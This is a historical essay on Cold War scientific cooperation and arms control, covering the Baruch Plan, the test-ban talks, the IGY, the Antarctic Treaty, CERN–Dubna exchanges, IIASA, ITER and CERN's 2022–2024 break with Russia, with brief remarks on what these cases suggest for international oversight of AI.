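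Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite sequence in reply. According to a contemporary newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he wanted states to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. The veto would stay. The United States would therefore disarm first and rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating. In July Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

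Soviet documents show that in October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Four weeks later Stalin approved a new point calling for permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes these exchanges but cautions that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Skobeltsyn's advice seems to have changed the Soviet Union's public proposal, but there is no sign that it changed Stalin's aims.

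At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The vote suggests that the Soviet government valued its veto because, without it, it would have faced similar majorities whenever the UN had to decide who had broken the rules. The delegates did not disagree in this way about the physics. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) approved the findings of the commission's scientific committee, on which Soviet scientists sat, including the finding that uranium and thorium play "a unique role" in atomic energy.

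### Why the plan failed

Stalin's pursuit of his own bomb explains much of his refusal of Baruch's proposal. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says he refused because he was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. "Close" is an exaggeration, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949, but the rest fits the Soviet evidence. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up the American one.

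The American terms were also hard to accept. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would reveal both, and the United States would then decide whether to continue. Many American officials saw the bomb as a substitute for the large army they were sending home, and Groves expected the American monopoly to last for many years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the leading wartime science administrators, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was much more accurate, but few officials acted as if they believed it.

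Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote their study with AI in mind, consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They give particular weight to a problem with inspections that better diplomacy could not have removed. Inspectors would have needed so much access to reassure the United States that what they learned would have frightened the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe give less weight to the dispute over the veto because, as Wallace and others pointed out at the time, if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whether or not anyone had a veto.

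This seems right, but it limits what the case can show about the Authority. The governments never set it up, so nobody found out whether its engineers would have caught a cheat. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that Soviet sources are limited. The case is more informative about the influence of scientists. In two months Oppenheimer and four colleagues produced a plan so radical that it would have sounded absurd a year earlier, and it became the basis of American policy. Truman, who already thought Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist", then gave the plan to Baruch, and the scientists had little influence over what Baruch did with it. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn the politics and find allies, since their influence on the political debate may matter more than a little extra research.

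Governments later settled for less than Baruch's plan, founding the IAEA in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on lessons for AI, contrasts this much weaker agency with Baruch's powerful monopoly and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible. Current proposals for an AI inspectorate are generally closer to the IAEA than to Baruch's plan. IAEA inspectors have worked for decades while nations owned the reactors, an arrangement the consultants thought hopeless, so the consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspection. They were still partly right, because Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection in the 1980s, and the states that already had bombs never had to give them up to join.

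### Counting earthquakes in Geneva

A ban on nuclear tests was one such partial measure. By 1958 fallout from tests in the atmosphere had alarmed people in many countries, and President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts first work out whether anyone could detect violations of a ban. The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania sent one each. Scoville called the meeting in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article released by the CIA.

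Explosions in the air were easier to monitor because they produce pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. An underground explosion may produce only a tremor, which has to be distinguished from the many natural tremors each year. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a paper for the US National Security Council, estimated that the existing American network had a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting underground explosions of ten kilotons or more, but could not identify them as nuclear. (The Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen kilotons.) The best clue was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so a seismometer that records an initial pull has probably recorded an earthquake.

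Reading that first movement required many stations, placed fairly close together. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, the experts proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, spaced from 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart. They expected this network to have a good chance of identifying underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year of that size or larger would still look suspicious, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

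Some of the experts' solutions were as much diplomatic as technical. For example, when the control organisation needed air samples from above a country's territory, that country's own aircraft would collect them with foreign observers on board, according to the CIA article. The size of the network was also a compromise. Western experts had started from about 650 posts, which might have identified explosions down to one kiloton, while the Soviet experts had started from little more than a hundred.

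All the delegations agreed that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. This was an impressive result for seven weeks' work between Cold War enemies, but there was very little evidence behind the underground figures. The experts had the seismic record of only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, from September 1957. Time's *The Atom* traces the American estimate of five kilotons to that single test.

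### From five kilotons to twenty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened political negotiations in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had set off several more underground explosions in Nevada. The tremors were weaker than the Rainier test had led seismologists to expect, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read at a distance. On 5 January 1959 the White House published its scientific advisers' conclusions that the detection network already agreed in Geneva would identify underground explosions only down to about twenty kilotons, four times the original figure, and that many more earthquakes would look suspicious.

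Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a sufficiently large cavern could in principle reduce the shaking of the ground by a factor of about 300. A country might therefore disguise a fairly big test as a small tremor. Nobody had yet dug such a cavern or tested a bomb in one, but American and British scientists who reviewed the idea agreed that the "large hole" had introduced "a new kind of uncertainty", in the words of the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*.

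A panel of seismologists under Lloyd Berkner, who had earlier advised the State Department on scientific exchange, reported that better instruments and extra unmanned stations could restore much of the lost capability. Scientists revise estimates all the time, but the Soviet government had accepted the Geneva report as a settled basis for a treaty, and it suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. Its negotiators refused to consider the new data for most of 1959. Experts from the three countries met to discuss it at the end of that year, but they could not agree and filed separate statements. Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts.

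The scientific revision mattered so much because each tremor that the network could not identify was a possible reason to send foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. The more tremors went unidentified, the more visits there might be. The United States thought it needed the visits to deter cheating, while the Soviet government saw them as an opportunity for spying. The two sides ended up arguing over the number of inspections a year. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was offering two or three. Seismologists could estimate the chance that seven inspections would catch a violation, but they could not determine from seismology how large that chance needed to be, or how much spying a government should tolerate in return.

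### Gilpin's criticism of the experts

In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), the political scientist Robert Gilpin used the Geneva conference as a central case in attacking the belief that scientists could settle the facts first and leave the politics to diplomats. Calling a control system "effective" requires deciding how small a secret test would matter militarily and how much risk of cheating is tolerable. According to Gilpin, the American government had decided neither question when it sent its scientists to Geneva. They negotiated answers without political guidance, which their government then had to defend or disown. The Soviet government was more careful and included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, in its delegation.

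Gilpin also noticed that scientists' technical judgements tended to match their politics. Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, emphasised the ways a country might cheat, while Hans Bethe, who favoured one, emphasised the ways to detect cheating. Both were excellent physicists, and neither needed to be dishonest to arrive at his emphasis. When data are limited, people have to choose which possibilities to investigate, and they naturally choose the ones that worry them.

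The compromise over the number of posts supports Gilpin, since there was no seismological reason to choose five kilotons, but his criticism applies more to the governments than to the scientists. The delegates had only one underground test to study, and better instructions would not have changed that. Diplomats working alone might not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept, even in principle, foreign staff at control posts on its soil. The conference also led directly to the political negotiations. Its mistake was to present a provisional estimate as a finished agreement, with no accepted procedure for changing it.

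### The treaty of 1963 and the Pugwash meetings

The negotiating conference broke up in January 1962, and a subcommittee of a larger disarmament body took over its work, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). The Cuban missile crisis that October gave both sides a reason to agree on something quickly. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty left out the control posts and inspectors because each country could watch for the banned tests with its own instruments. The governments reached agreement by dropping the problem the experts had worked hardest on. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop the arms race, and countries carried out more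 than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Admirers of scientific diplomacy often give part of the credit for the treaty to Pugwash, a series of private meetings on nuclear weapons and world affairs. The first took place in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 participants, mostly scientists, from ten countries. They came as individuals and, at least officially, did not have to defend their governments' positions. At the meetings, American and Soviet scientists could try out ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer.

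The clearest example is the test ban. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, which they called "black boxes", to reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In December Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory, and the timing suggests that Pugwash probably helped the idea reach him. But the Americans did not consider three stations and a few inspections enough, and the treaty the governments signed eight months later needed no black boxes. So even in this case, Pugwash did not produce the agreement.

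It is harder to judge the larger claim that years of meetings taught Soviet officials to think differently about arms control. Participants' memoirs are a major source for it, and people tend to remember their own meetings as important. The Soviet government also decided which of its scientists could travel, so those who came may have been useful because they already had influence with it. Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which shows that their work was highly regarded but doesn't establish its effects.

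Informal contacts could also mislead. Khrushchev believed the United States would accept three inspections, partly because of what his officials reported from private conversations with Americans, including Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The Americans denied making this offer. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections, and felt cheated when Washington asked for more.

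### The Group of Scientific Experts

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963, but a full test ban took almost thirty more years, largely because the nuclear powers wanted to go on testing new weapons. The technical doubts of 1959 were genuine, but they also gave a respectable argument to people who opposed a ban for other reasons.

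In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva took up a Swedish proposal and created the Group of Scientific Experts, which had a more modest task than the experts of 1958. It was to design and test a system for exchanging seismic data among countries. Under its terms of reference, it was not to assess whether the system was good enough to verify a test ban. The group could therefore report what a given set of stations would detect without telling any government that this was sufficient.

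This restriction probably helped the group to last. It kept meeting through the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers were very bad and talks on a full ban had stopped. It also tested its system, which nobody had had time to do in 1958. In 1984, in 1991 and again from 1995, dozens of countries sent readings from their stations to shared data centres, and the group learned which links failed and how long the analysis took. When governments negotiated a complete ban between 1994 and 1996, they could base much of its seismic monitoring on a system that was already running. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts of 1958 had wanted on land, along with instruments that detect sound and sample the air for radioactive material.

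The group could not make the governments want a ban. The end of the Cold War did much more to bring that about, and by the time the treaty negotiations began, the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States had stopped testing. The group also could not decide who would count as an inspector, what evidence would justify a visit or what would happen to a country caught cheating. Diplomats had to settle those questions, and some governments still did not accept the result. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, but said it would keep its monitoring stations running.

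## What did Cold War rivals achieve through joint science?

Seismologists working on the test ban had to study a subject their governments were already disputing. Other scientists from the two blocs collaborated on subjects that worried their governments less, such as measuring the upper atmosphere or colliding protons. Several of these collaborations outlasted the Cold War.

### The International Geophysical Year

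At a private gathering in Silver Spring, Maryland, in April 1950, a few scientists proposed a worldwide programme of polar observations for 1957 and 1958, according to *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008). The guests included Lloyd Berkner, the State Department's adviser on scientific exchange. Countries had already coordinated polar observations twice, in 1882–83 and 1932–33. The new plan grew to cover the whole Earth and became the International Geophysical Year (IGY), which ran for eighteen months from July 1957. Scientists from 67 countries took part, and the United States made more than 1,100 grants worth over $43 million, according to *The International Geophysical Year* in Issues in Science and Technology.

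The committee in charge represented international scientific unions rather than countries, as the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* explains. Each country chose and paid for its own observations, so no government had to fund a rival or put its scientists under a foreign director. The countries shared their readings through World Data Centres, which were supposed to make them freely available to everyone. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Doing Things with Data* treats this exchange as the most important part of the programme. The United States and the Soviet Union each ran a centre, so neither had to rely on the other's archive.

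The Soviet Academy of Sciences avoided taking a position when the first invitation arrived in September 1952. Stalin died the following March, and within a week the academy's president indicated that the Soviet Union would join, as Silva Neto and Kojevnikov recount in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. Soviet leaders wanted recognition for their science after years of isolation, and the United States wanted data from a huge territory its own scientists could not enter. Much of that data also had military uses. Measurements of the upper atmosphere help with military radio, for example, and measurements of gravity help missiles hit their targets.

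Neither side shared its rockets, although both used them to launch satellites for the IGY. In May 1955 the US National Security Council approved a scientific satellite on the basis of NSC 5520, a policy paper that also recommended developing reconnaissance satellites. Two months later Eisenhower's press secretary presented the scientific satellite as the American contribution to the IGY in *Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955*. According to The Space Review, the historians Stephen Ambrose and Walter McDougall developed the theory in the 1980s that the government wanted a harmless satellite to establish a right to fly over other countries, which spy satellites would later need. Historians still disagree about how much this influenced the decision. The Soviet Union set the precedent for overflight in October 1957, when Sputnik crossed dozens of countries and no government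 formally objected.

American satellites soon discovered the Van Allen belts, zones of charged particles held in place by the Earth's magnetic field. Physics Today's *The genesis of the International Geophysical Year* counts the belts among the IGY's visible legacies. But in August and September 1958 the United States also ran a secret military experiment. It exploded three small nuclear bombs high above the South Atlantic to see whether it could create an artificial belt, and used one of its IGY satellites, Explorer 4, to measure the result. The public learned of the tests only in March 1959, from the New York Times. The rule of open data therefore covered what governments had agreed to measure together, but they could still keep other measurements secret.

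### How Taiwan's membership drove China out

The IGY organisers wanted mainland China to take part because they could hardly study the Earth without it. But the communist government in Beijing and the Nationalist government in Taiwan both claimed to represent the whole country. In 1952 the organisers reportedly invited both governments' academies. *China and the International Geophysical Year* (Wang and Zhang, 2010) draws on Chinese archives and diaries to trace what followed.

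The academy in Beijing waited to see what the Soviet Union would do, then joined the International Geophysical Year (IGY) in 1955 after a visiting Soviet delegation encouraged it to. The academy warned that it would find it difficult to take part if Taiwan did, and the organisers replied that Taiwan had not formed a committee. Chinese scientists then used the IGY to get money for geophysics. They raised the number of participating weather stations from five to ninety and built two new observatories in Lhasa. Zhu Kezhen, the meteorologist who led the Chinese committee, wrote that the foreign currency for the new stations' instruments was more than double what the Nationalists had spent on all scientific research in a year.

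In September 1956 Chinese scientists attended an IGY conference in Barcelona, which alarmed the US State Department. One of its officials prompted the Nationalist embassy to act, and Taiwan's academy soon applied to join and demanded that the organisers remove the People's Republic from the list. The organisers refused, but felt obliged to admit Taiwan because it belonged to their parent body. As a compromise, they offered to drop the word "national" from every country's committee and to list one Chinese committee in "Peking" and another in "Taipei".

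Zhu and his colleagues wanted to protest but stay in the IGY, though they had worked out that they could still get foreign data through the Soviet Union if China left. The foreign ministry overruled them, and China withdrew just before the IGY began. Its stations kept measuring, and some of their data reached the centre in Moscow, where Americans could get it, as Berkner told a military college in Washington in 1959. But Chinese science still suffered. Without a foreign deadline, the monthly weather reports stopped after September 1957, and the reports on earthquakes and magnetism never appeared. Scientists like Zhu, who had argued for more contact with the West, now looked naive to their own government.

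Wang and Zhang conclude that states on both sides determined how scientists could work together, and their evidence supports this. The organisers tried to stay out of politics by dealing with academies, but they still had to decide which academies counted as Chinese. That question had no scientific answer, and the State Department understood this and took advantage of it.

### Why science became the permitted activity in Antarctica

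Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. During the IGY, twelve countries worked on the continent, and the Soviet Union built stations in the sector that Australia claimed. The Australian foreign minister, Richard Casey, called Soviet plans for regular flights "most menacing". He feared that the Soviet scientists would stay after the IGY and that Moscow would announce a claim. Shapley, in *Antarctic Treaty*, considers this fear the immediate impetus for the treaty.

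American policy at first was to keep Antarctica under friendly control and "exclude our most probable enemies", according to a policy statement in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*. Officials also considered making a formal claim. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) refers to a policy of announcing no claim until the International Geophysical Year (IGY) was no longer a major factor. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to deny the Soviet Union any voice in running Antarctica, but by October 1959 the government had decided the opposite. The U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* instructed American negotiators not to sign a treaty unless the Soviet Union signed it too. The most likely reason is that Soviet scientists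 were already there and nobody had a practical way of removing them.

The twelve countries signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Its text, published by the UK Foreign Office as *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), suspends the territorial dispute. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, so a new base brings no legal advantage. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers and military equipment may support research. Article III calls for the parties to exchange plans, staff and results. With annexation and military activity ruled out, research was the main thing left for governments to do in Antarctica.

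Research also became a condition of political influence. The original twelve have a permanent vote, but under Article IX a country that joins later can vote only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity", such as running a station. Decisions need the agreement of every voting country. A government that joins later and wants a say over the continent's future therefore has to fund research, even if the science doesn't interest it. China could not easily join at first, because the treaty was open only to members of the United Nations and to states that all the voting parties agreed to invite. American negotiators had insisted on such a restriction. China acceded in 1983.

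The 1959 Antarctic Treaty lets any voting country send its own nationals to inspect any station, ship or aircraft in Antarctica, at any time, without an invitation and with complete freedom of access. It sets no limit on the number of inspections. That same year, the Soviet government was resisting inspections on its own soil in the test-ban talks. It could accept them in Antarctica because it had few secrets there.

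Some of the bargaining over science was political. According to *Cold Calculations*, the United States resisted a ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica more than any other country, because it wanted to keep the option of "peaceful" explosions for scientific exploration. Countries in the southern hemisphere feared the fallout and pressed the United States to accept one. Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans all nuclear explosions there, whatever their purpose.

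The International Geophysical Year (IGY) helped bring about the Antarctic Treaty, but it was not the only cause. *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty* (2009) describes Earth scientists' popular claim that the IGY created the treaty as a "creation myth" that combines an important truth with a good deal of misinformation and leaves out the many non-scientists who had argued for international control since 1910. The IGY gave diplomats a working example, and under Article II freedom of research continues as it was applied during the IGY. The IGY also brought in the Soviet stations that made the dispute over sovereignty urgent. The diplomats then found a legal formula that let every government say it had conceded nothing.

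### Dubna, the Eastern CERN

In August 1955, Soviet scientists met CERN staff at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They informally proposed that the Soviet Union join CERN, but were turned down. That November Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister responsible for atomic weapons and energy, advised the Communist Party's leaders to build their own laboratory. He believed that the United States had orchestrated CERN and that a Soviet subscription would not guarantee access if there were "possible complications". *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto) quotes his memorandum. Vannikov also wanted the new laboratory to exchange data and staff with CERN, so the plan for a competitor included cooperation from the beginning.

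Eleven socialist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in March 1956, at a formerly secret Soviet site in Dubna, north of Moscow. They left the word "Eastern" out of its name, much as CERN's founders had struck "European" from their description of possible members. Like CERN, Dubna had several member states and a powerful accelerator. But the Soviet Union paid 47% of the budget, far above CERN's cap for a single state, while China paid 20% and the others between 1% and 7% each. Soviet leaders used Dubna to bring in scientists from allied countries and to strengthen their leadership of the bloc. China left in the mid-1960s, after its break with Moscow.

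CERN and Dubna began exchanging physicists in 1960. CERN had approved the visits the previous December, on condition that they were reciprocal. Three physicists from Dubna arrived that July for six months, and two from CERN later went to Dubna. The visits involved little money or equipment.

In 1967 a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, reached 76 billion electronvolts, more than twice the energy of CERN's largest machine. CERN agreed to supply equipment for extracting its beam and sorting the particles, and in return CERN's physicists could experiment at energies they could not reach at their own laboratory. Soviet physicists got new instruments and learned how to run them by working in mixed teams at CERN. The arrangement also let Western Europe show independence from the United States. France had made its own agreement in 1966 to send a large particle detector, as part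 of President de Gaulle's opening to Moscow. One Italian adviser to CERN considered the Serpukhov project more political than scientific.

Western export controls complicated the shipment. The equipment included 22 commercial components from France, Sweden, West Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and CERN's managers had to ask several governments for permission. The Europeans agreed, and Swiss officials interpreted their rules generously. The United States refused to release a laser and some similar equipment, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find a replacement. The physicists could therefore share almost everything, but not the few parts a government considered strategically important.

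Equipment for the CERN-Serpukhov collaboration left Geneva in June 1968, two months before the Warsaw Pact invaded Czechoslovakia. The teams still finished their first joint experiments by the end of the year. Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) reported that this was the first time Western and Soviet scientists had worked on one instrument with each side supplying part of it.

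American physicists were slower to make such arrangements, partly because both superpowers insisted on exchanging equal numbers of visitors and equal amounts of information. In 1970 Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, tried to catch up by proposing a joint study of future accelerators with the Soviet Union alone. He was annoyed that Soviet and European physicists had been meeting without Americans, and worried about CERN's plans for a bigger machine. The Soviet academy declined to exclude the Europeans, since it gained more by dealing with both. Hof and colleagues conclude that cooperation in particle physics often grew out of competition, including competition between Western allies. Physicists talked for decades about a single "world accelerator", but governments never built one.

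CERN's managers knew how far they depended on diplomacy. In 1974 they delayed renewing their agreements with the East until they could see the outcome of the European security conference that ended in Helsinki the next year. They signed a new protocol with the Soviet Union in July 1975, three weeks before the Helsinki summit.

### A think tank for "universal" problems

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) brought the two blocs together to work on public policy. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to compare ways of managing something complicated, such as a power grid or a river basin. President Johnson proposed a joint centre in 1966 and asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore the idea. Bundy's main Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and son-in-law of Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin. After years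 of negotiation, scientific bodies from twelve countries signed the charter in October 1972, and the institute moved into a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna.

IIASA's members were academies and similar organisations rather than governments, so East Germans could take part although the United States and Britain did not yet recognise East Germany as a state. The IGY had also relied on scientific bodies, but China still withdrew. Non-governmental membership worked at IIASA because both superpowers wanted the institute to exist, so neither had a reason to force the question of recognition. Governments still supplied much of the money, and Gvishiani was clearly not acting as a private citizen.

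The founders chose the subjects with similar care, distinguishing "global" problems, which cross borders, from "universal" ones, which every country has at home, such as running hospitals or supplying a city with water. Planners from capitalist and communist countries could compare methods for universal problems without arguing about whose system had caused them. Military questions stayed off the programme, although systems analysis owed much of its early development to military planning.

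In *The power of systems* (2016), the historian Egle Rindzeviciute argues that this apolitical language made IIASA politically useful. The institute was a rare zone of freedom, in Rindzeviciute's account, where Soviet scientists could read Western work and try out new ideas. Soviet officials could approve these contacts because they seemed technical. Rindzeviciute argues that the models eventually undermined Soviet ideas of government, because planners who study how a complex system reacts to interference are less likely to believe that orders from the top will produce the intended result. Andersson and Rindzeviciute (2012) similarly argue in *The political life of prediction* that forecasting turned the future into a space of "neutral or apolitical governance". Rivals may well find it easier to discuss the distant future together than current decisions such as next year's budget.

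The sociologist Dayé (2018) praises the book for combining archival research with interviews. The book shows convincingly how IIASA gave Soviet scientists access to people and ideas. IIASA's effect on Soviet government is harder to establish, since Soviet officials had many other reasons to doubt central planning by the 1980s.

IIASA's work on acid rain had a more visible effect. Its researchers built a computer model that estimated where sulphur from each European country would fall and what it would cost to reduce the damage. Negotiators from both halves of Europe came to trust the model and used it to prepare a 1994 agreement on cutting sulphur emissions. The Cold War was over by then, but scientists from the two blocs had developed the model together during it.

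The Reagan administration saw less value in the institute. Suspicious of Soviet espionage and technology transfer, it stopped American government funding at the end of 1982. The US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society withdrew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took over the American membership with private money. Non-governmental membership therefore let IIASA keep Americans involved after their government had lost interest, though with a smaller budget. The institute still works today, mainly on what IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years* calls the global challenges of the 21st century.

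### ITER, and whether science eased the rivalry

Three years after his government stopped funding IIASA, Reagan endorsed a much more expensive joint project. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for the widest practical international collaboration on fusion energy. This led to ITER, an experimental reactor intended to show that fusion can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began designing it together in 1988.

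By then fusion had long ceased to be secret. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, had revealed much of the Soviet work on controlled fusion during a visit to Britain in 1956. ITER was designed as a tokamak, a Soviet invention that holds hot gas in a magnetic field and has little to do with bombs. Fusion research that could help weapons designers, such as compressing fuel pellets with lasers, stayed in national laboratories. Even so, US Defense Department officials worried that the project would give the Soviet Union advanced technology.

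Gorbachev wanted to show that relations could improve, and fusion was a convenient subject because any commercial benefit was decades away. His adviser Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, had promoted the idea. Scientists from the same four parties had been designing a reactor on paper since the late 1970s, in a workshop under the International Atomic Energy Agency. They kept working through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the bitter arguments over missiles in Europe, but they did not get a commitment to a joint project until the two leaders wanted something to agree on.

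The timing of the other cases also suggests that political leaders usually moved first. The international physics union tried to bring in Soviet physicists in 1947 but made no progress until after Stalin's death. The IGY and Dubna followed the thaw of the mid-1950s, and IIASA opened during the détente of the early 1970s. Scientists had also been willing to cooperate when relations were poor, so their willingness cannot explain the timing.

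Scientists also pushed for cooperation themselves. Soviet nuclear physicists used the prestige they had earned from the bomb to lobby for foreign contacts, and Velikhov had a project ready when Gorbachev needed one. Political leaders had to decide to start a collaboration, but once it had begun, it could often continue through a crisis as long as they did not interfere. The first physicists from Dubna reached CERN in July 1960, two months after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

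There is much less evidence that joint science made the superpowers less hostile. Through the 1960s and 1970s, while physicists travelled between Geneva and Serpukhov, both governments built thousands of nuclear weapons. The Antarctic Treaty did remove one possible source of conflict, but mainly through its rules on territory and weapons. ITER came too late to have much effect on the rivalry that had produced it. When the partners signed the agreement on its detailed engineering design in July 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia signed in its place.

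## What happens to joint science when war or sanctions come?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so their joint projects never had to survive a war between the partners. Since 2022 several projects have come closer to facing one. When Russia invaded Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, about a thousand scientists from Russian institutes were working on CERN's experiments. CERN later ended its cooperation with Russia. In 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran. Iran and Israel both belong to SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan modelled on CERN, and both were still members three months into the war.

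### How CERN's Council broke with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, so its delegates could attend Council meetings but not vote. Its institutes took part in experiments under a five-year agreement from 2019. On 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes. The resolution, in CERN's *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council* (2022), cites the ban on military work in CERN's convention, calls collaboration across borders "a driver for peace", and states that aggression "runs against the values for which the Organization stands".

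However, the ban covers only CERN's own research. The delegates were openly applying their governments' foreign policy. They noted in their resolution that all 23 member states had just voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion.

On 25 March, the Council also suspended joint committees and events and stopped giving contracts to newcomers from Russian and Belarusian institutes, according to the European Physical Society's notice *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022). CERN's managers had already halted exchanges of money, materials and staff with both countries. But Russian scientists already on the experiments could carry on.

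In June 2022 CERN's Council said it intended to end the Russian agreement when it expired. According to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council had to act because the agreement would renew automatically for another five years unless one side gave six months' written notice. Some governments wanted CERN to go further. Fabiola Gianotti, then Director-General, said the decision left "the door ajar" for later cooperation, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*.

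On 15 December 2023, CERN's Council made the final decision to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). Russians and Belarusians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay.

CERN's own rules governed these decisions. The paper put to the Council in March 2022, CERN (2022), specifies a two-thirds majority of all member states, which then meant 16 of 23. That threshold gives no protection when 16 governments agree, and Russia had no vote. Some of those involved were unhappy. One participant said in autumn 2023, "Something is about to be broken, and it will be hard to repair," according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia*, which relies mostly on anonymous sources.

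### Who had to leave, and who signed the papers

Estimates of how many people the break affected depend on who is counted. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) gives a figure of about 1,000 scientists, which is for the period before the invasion and includes several hundred from Dubna, whose institute kept its own agreement with CERN. Swissinfo put the number affected at over 400, and The Moscow Times (2024) put it at about 500.

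Around 90 of them found posts at European or American institutes and could continue. CERN's managers gave priority to people essential to the machines and to a few dozen who could not safely return to Russia or had personal reasons not to. Some had signed statements against the Russian government. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

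CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. These losses were manageable for a laboratory with an annual budget of more than a billion francs, but the lost expertise was harder to replace. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research, thought that the teams had passed on the Russians' knowledge in most cases but that there might be "exceptions where science will suffer".

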